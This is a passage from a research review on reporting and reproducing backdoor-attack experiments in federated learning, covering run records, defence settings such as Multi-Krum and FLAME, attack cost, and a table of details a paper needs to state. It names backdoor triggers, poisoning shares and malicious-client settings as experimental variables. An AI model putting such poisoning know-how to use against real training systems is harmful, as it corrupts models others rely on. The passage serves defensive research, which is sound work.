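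*Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* (2026) describes software that creates such a record automatically. Before training starts, it saves the full configuration, the code version and details of the computer. It also derives separate random numbers for each round, client and stage of the experiment. This matters when comparing attacks, because if a program uses one stream of random numbers for everything, an attack that draws a few extra will change which clients the server selects later.

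Such a record can still miss changes to the code or data. The code version doesn't include changes that the experimenter hadn't saved to the project's history. For some datasets, the software also stores a digital fingerprint of the file that describes the data, but this doesn't show whether the data files themselves have changed.

Lian and colleagues released more than most, including the results of every run and seed, their settings, and written reports of failures and departures from the plan. The saved models were too large for the hosting site. They also tested all 15 combinations of the divided trigger's four pieces, so readers can check whether the whole pattern is needed.

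### What a paper needs to report

Results for a defence are hard to interpret without its settings, because defences of different strength can share a name. With ten updates per round, for example, Multi-Krum keeps five in Subramanian and colleagues' experiments and seven in Qin and colleagues', while BackFed's version rejects exactly as many updates as are malicious. Subramanian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by listing the settings for each defence, including the amount of noise that FLAME adds.

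*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* recommends reporting the computing time, memory and communication each method needs, and how its results change when the attacker or defender knows less than assumed. Computing time matters for attacks such as IBA, which makes malicious clients train until their trigger works well enough, so they could miss a server's deadline.

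To reproduce a backdoor result in federated learning, a reader needs the following information.

| Part of the experiment | What to state |
|---|---|
| Data | Version of the dataset, number of images, splitting rule and its parameter, images per client |
| Model | Network, starting parameters, clean accuracy before the attack |
| Image preparation | Scaling, random crops and flips, and whether the trigger comes before or after them |
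| Honest clients | Total number, number per round, selection method, passes over the data, batch size, learning rate |
| Server | Weighting, divisor and learning rate for every rule, all defence settings, anything the server knows about the attack |
| Malicious clients | Number, how often they take part, whether they share data, share of examples poisoned, passes, scaling |
| Trigger | Size, position and colour, or how the attacker optimises it; target label; source classes |
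| Timing | Start and end of the attack, rounds afterwards, rounds behind each reported number |
| ASR test | Number of images, whether they include the target class, ASR of a clean model |
| Clean accuracy | Results with and without the attack, and with and without the defence |
| Personalised models | Private layers, clients tested, method of averaging, results for each client |
| Repeats | Number of runs, what changes between them, spread of the results |
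| Cost | Extra time, memory and communication for attackers and defenders |
| Records | Code and library versions, configuration files, random seeds, results for each round, failed runs |
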